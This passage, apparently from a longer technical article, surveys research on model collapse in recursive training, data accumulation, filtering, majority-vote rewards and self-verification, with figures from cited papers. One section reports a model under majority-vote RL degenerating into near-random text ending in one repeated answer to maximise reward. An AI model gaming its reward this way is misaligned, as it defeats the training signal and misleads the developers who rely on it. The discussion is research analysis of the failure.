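Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1. Shumailov and colleagues use this unbiased estimate and still prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the random errors multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance, so the variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should therefore study single runs, because developers train one sequence of models, not an average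 of many. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves a similar result for a mixture of two Gaussians.

Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 samples per generation, the maximum-likelihood estimate loses on average only 0.01% of the variance each time, so 99% remains after 100 generations.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each generation wrote a continuation of every 64-token block in the training set, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The model fine-tuned on real text had a perplexity of 34 on real test data (lower is better), and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of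 the original data, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

In the Gaussian example, each generation's samples replace the previous ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that the real data don't disappear when someone trains a model, and ask what happens if synthetic data accumulate alongside them. They analyze linear regression, in which each model fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data and then generates new data with random noise. If E is the expected error of the first model, the error after n generations is

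- E × n if new data replace old data;
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times E if new data replaces the old, and 1.63 times E if the data accumulates. Accumulation limits the error because generation i supplies only 1/i of the data, so its noise has 1/i of the effect on the fitted line and 1/i² of the effect on the squared error.

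Experiments with small language models were consistent with this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Test loss rose over the generations when they replaced the old data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated data. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, they also tried replacing the old data with a growing amount of synthetic data. Performance still got worse, though more slowly.

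Models can lose some variety even when the error is bounded. In an experiment with images of faces, the error rose slowly despite accumulation. The later models still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

Part of the dispute since then has been about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, a model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another, looking at the same graph, said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

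Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely for large models trained on web data, because developers keep the real data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare data but can't say how much. *Position* (2026), a separate paper about low-resource communities, warns that generated text can easily overwhelm the small amount of real text available in some languages.

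Other researchers are more pessimistic. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and nearly impossible to reverse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalizing better. That proof doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model's error can stop falling and still stay bounded.

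Recent research has shifted towards identifying the conditions that cause collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that collapse depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data kept and how the training set grows. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources, but collapse spreads from models that have no stable source.

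### How good a filter must be

These results mostly concern unfiltered data. A filter changes what the model learns from, and the result depends on where the filter's judgements come from:

| Filter | What goes into the training set | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every output | Errors build up and rare outputs disappear |
| The model's own judgement | Outputs that the model rates highly or repeats often | The model becomes surer of its mistakes |
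| An external checker | Outputs that the checker accepts | The model learns the checker's mistakes |

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculate how good a filter has to be for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of generated answers that are correct, φ the probability that the filter keeps a correct answer, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple classifier with unlimited training data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if

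pφ > (1 − p)ψ,

and gets everything wrong if the inequality is reversed. The kept set must therefore contain more correct answers than wrong ones. If 60% of the generated answers are correct, no filter is necessary. If only 2% are correct, the filter must be more than 49 times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one. A model that rarely succeeds therefore needs a much better filter. (The same ratio determines whether sound solutions outnumber lucky ones under an answer key.)

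The requirement is less strict when wrong answers can differ from one another or come close to the truth. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, for 5 × 5 matrices. It came within 1% of the right values on 20.2% of matrices. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while a perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy.

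They also tried filters that kept every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the original when the filter let through a little over half of the wrong answers, so only about a third of the kept answers were correct. The formula would have allowed no more than a quarter of the wrong answers through. The difference is probably because many of the wrong answers were near misses. The original model came within 2% of the right values on 66.9% of matrices.

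A model that writes better summaries isn't always better at selecting them. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and kept the ones that a fine-tuned Llama 3 gave the highest probability. Training on these worked about as well as training on a random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better and produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 picked summaries that were easy to learn from. The new model's training data also included articles that the original hadn't trained on, so the filter wasn't the only source of improvement.

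That analysis covers one round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the model trains on filtered data repeatedly. In the paper's version of linear regression, the filter has its own estimate of the true line and rejects data too far from it. Filtering reduces random error, so the model can improve at first even if the filter is slightly wrong. But each round also moves the model closer to the filter's estimate. With enough data in later rounds, the model converges to that estimate whether or not it is right, and a stricter filter makes it converge faster.

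Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images that a second network scored as most realistic. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images became much worse. Filters trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and in some cases made the images worse. The best filter was trained on 60,000 real images, so it passed on information that was not in the generator's original training data.

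### Why a shortage of correct answers is a different failure

Suppose a model always answers 32 to the bakery question, where the right answer is 28. Rejection sampling discards every sample, so the question adds no training data and has no effect on the model. Without a filter, the model trains on its wrong answers, which makes 32 more likely.

The two problems also differ in timing. A shortage of correct answers appears in the first round, before the model has trained on its own output, and the few examples that remain can all be sound. Model collapse develops over several generations and can happen to a model that starts out well.

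Keeping the original text in the training data helps prevent collapse, but it doesn't supply correct answers to questions the model can't solve. Removing the checker adds answers to the empty dataset, but most of them are wrong.

Tail narrowing, the loss of rare solutions and hard questions over repeated rounds, is closer to model collapse. In both, whatever one round's samples happen to miss becomes rarer in the next. An answer key doesn't prevent this, because it checks each answer separately and doesn't measure variety. Filtering may even make the loss worse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a finding that biased selection can speed up collapse, and rejection sampling favours easy questions.

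This similarity suggests keeping correct solutions from earlier rounds instead of replacing them. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved their bound for unfiltered data in linear regression, so it doesn't guarantee that keeping them would preserve rare solutions.

### Majority voting instead of an answer key

When no answer key exists, a developer can sample many answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. The samples that match it become training data or receive a reward in RL. This works because correct answers tend to match one another, while wrong answers often differ. The correct answer only has to appear more often than any other answer, even if most samples are wrong.

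Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over many others. Out of 32 samples, about 6 are right and 11 give the common wrong answer. The wrong answer wins the vote about 85% of the time with 32 samples and about 99% of the time with 128. Extra samples therefore make majority voting more likely to pick the wrong answer, whereas with an answer key they make it more likely that a correct solution enters the dataset.

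Training then reinforces the mistake. If the probability of the common wrong answer rises from 35% to 60% and all the others shrink in proportion, the right answer falls from 20% to 12%, so the next vote is even more likely to be wrong. If the right answer had started at 35% and the wrong one at 20%, the same process would improve the model.

Majority voting therefore does not solve the problem of rare correct answers. It labels every question, including those where filtering with an answer key would leave no samples to train on. But a correct answer that appears in 1% of samples will almost never be the most common one, so these labels are usually wrong.

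In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used majority voting as the reward in RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each question 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. They trained it on three sets of math problems and tested it on others.

The early results were nearly as good as those of RL with an answer key. With every training set, the model's peak accuracy on the test problems was roughly double its starting accuracy. When trained on MATH or on past AIME problems, the model matched the peak of RL with an answer key. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance of RL with an answer key.

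Longer training on DAPO destroyed these gains. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. These outputs earn the highest possible reward because all 32 samples agree. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued for more than two passes over the data.

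This failure resembles late model collapse but has a different cause. In the Gaussian example, variety disappears because each generation is fitted to too few samples. Here, the reward itself favours a model that always gives the same answer, so even unlimited samples wouldn't remove the problem.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Correct labels for just 1% of DAPO were enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
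- **Fixing the labels.** They took the votes once, from the base model, and didn't update them. Training was much more stable and performance was similar. The base model's mistakes stay in the labels, but the model can't change the labels to suit its new habits.
- **Using easier questions.** They kept the third of the questions on which the base model's samples agreed most often. Accuracy continued to improve over three passes, and reached about the same level as RL with correct labels on all of DAPO.

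The last remedy needs no answer key, but it leaves out the hard questions. It may also keep a few that the model answers confidently but incorrectly.

Training on a very small set was also stable. When the model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without seeing their answers, its samples for each problem soon all gave the same answer. This left almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy stayed high.

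### Models that check their own answers

A model can also judge its outputs one at a time. This might work if checking a solution is easier than writing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure whether it does with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the outputs the model keeps − accuracy of all its outputs.

In the paper's example, a model gives five answers to a word problem, and three are correct, for an accuracy of 60%. The model keeps three answers, two of which are correct, for an accuracy of 66.7% and a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Measuring the gap before fine-tuning separates the model's ability to judge its answers from other effects of training, such as learning the answer format.

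Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in several families. Almost no method of checking answers helped the smallest models, even when they could solve some of the problems. Larger models did better, and with some checking methods, such as asking for reasoning and then a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute.

The gap also depended on the task. A model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for recognizing it. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model, even though the largest answered 41.5% correctly.

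The results on small sudoku puzzles are more relevant to rare success:

| Qwen2 model | Accuracy of all solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, but the three smaller models couldn't do it reliably enough to help. The largest model could, and about 26% of the solutions it kept were correct. This is a large improvement, but nearly three-quarters of the training data would still be wrong, whereas a short program could check every puzzle perfectly.

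Repeating the process brought little further benefit. On GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the 7-billion model, pass@k rose at small k but fell at large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize rare correct answers and converges on wrong ones.
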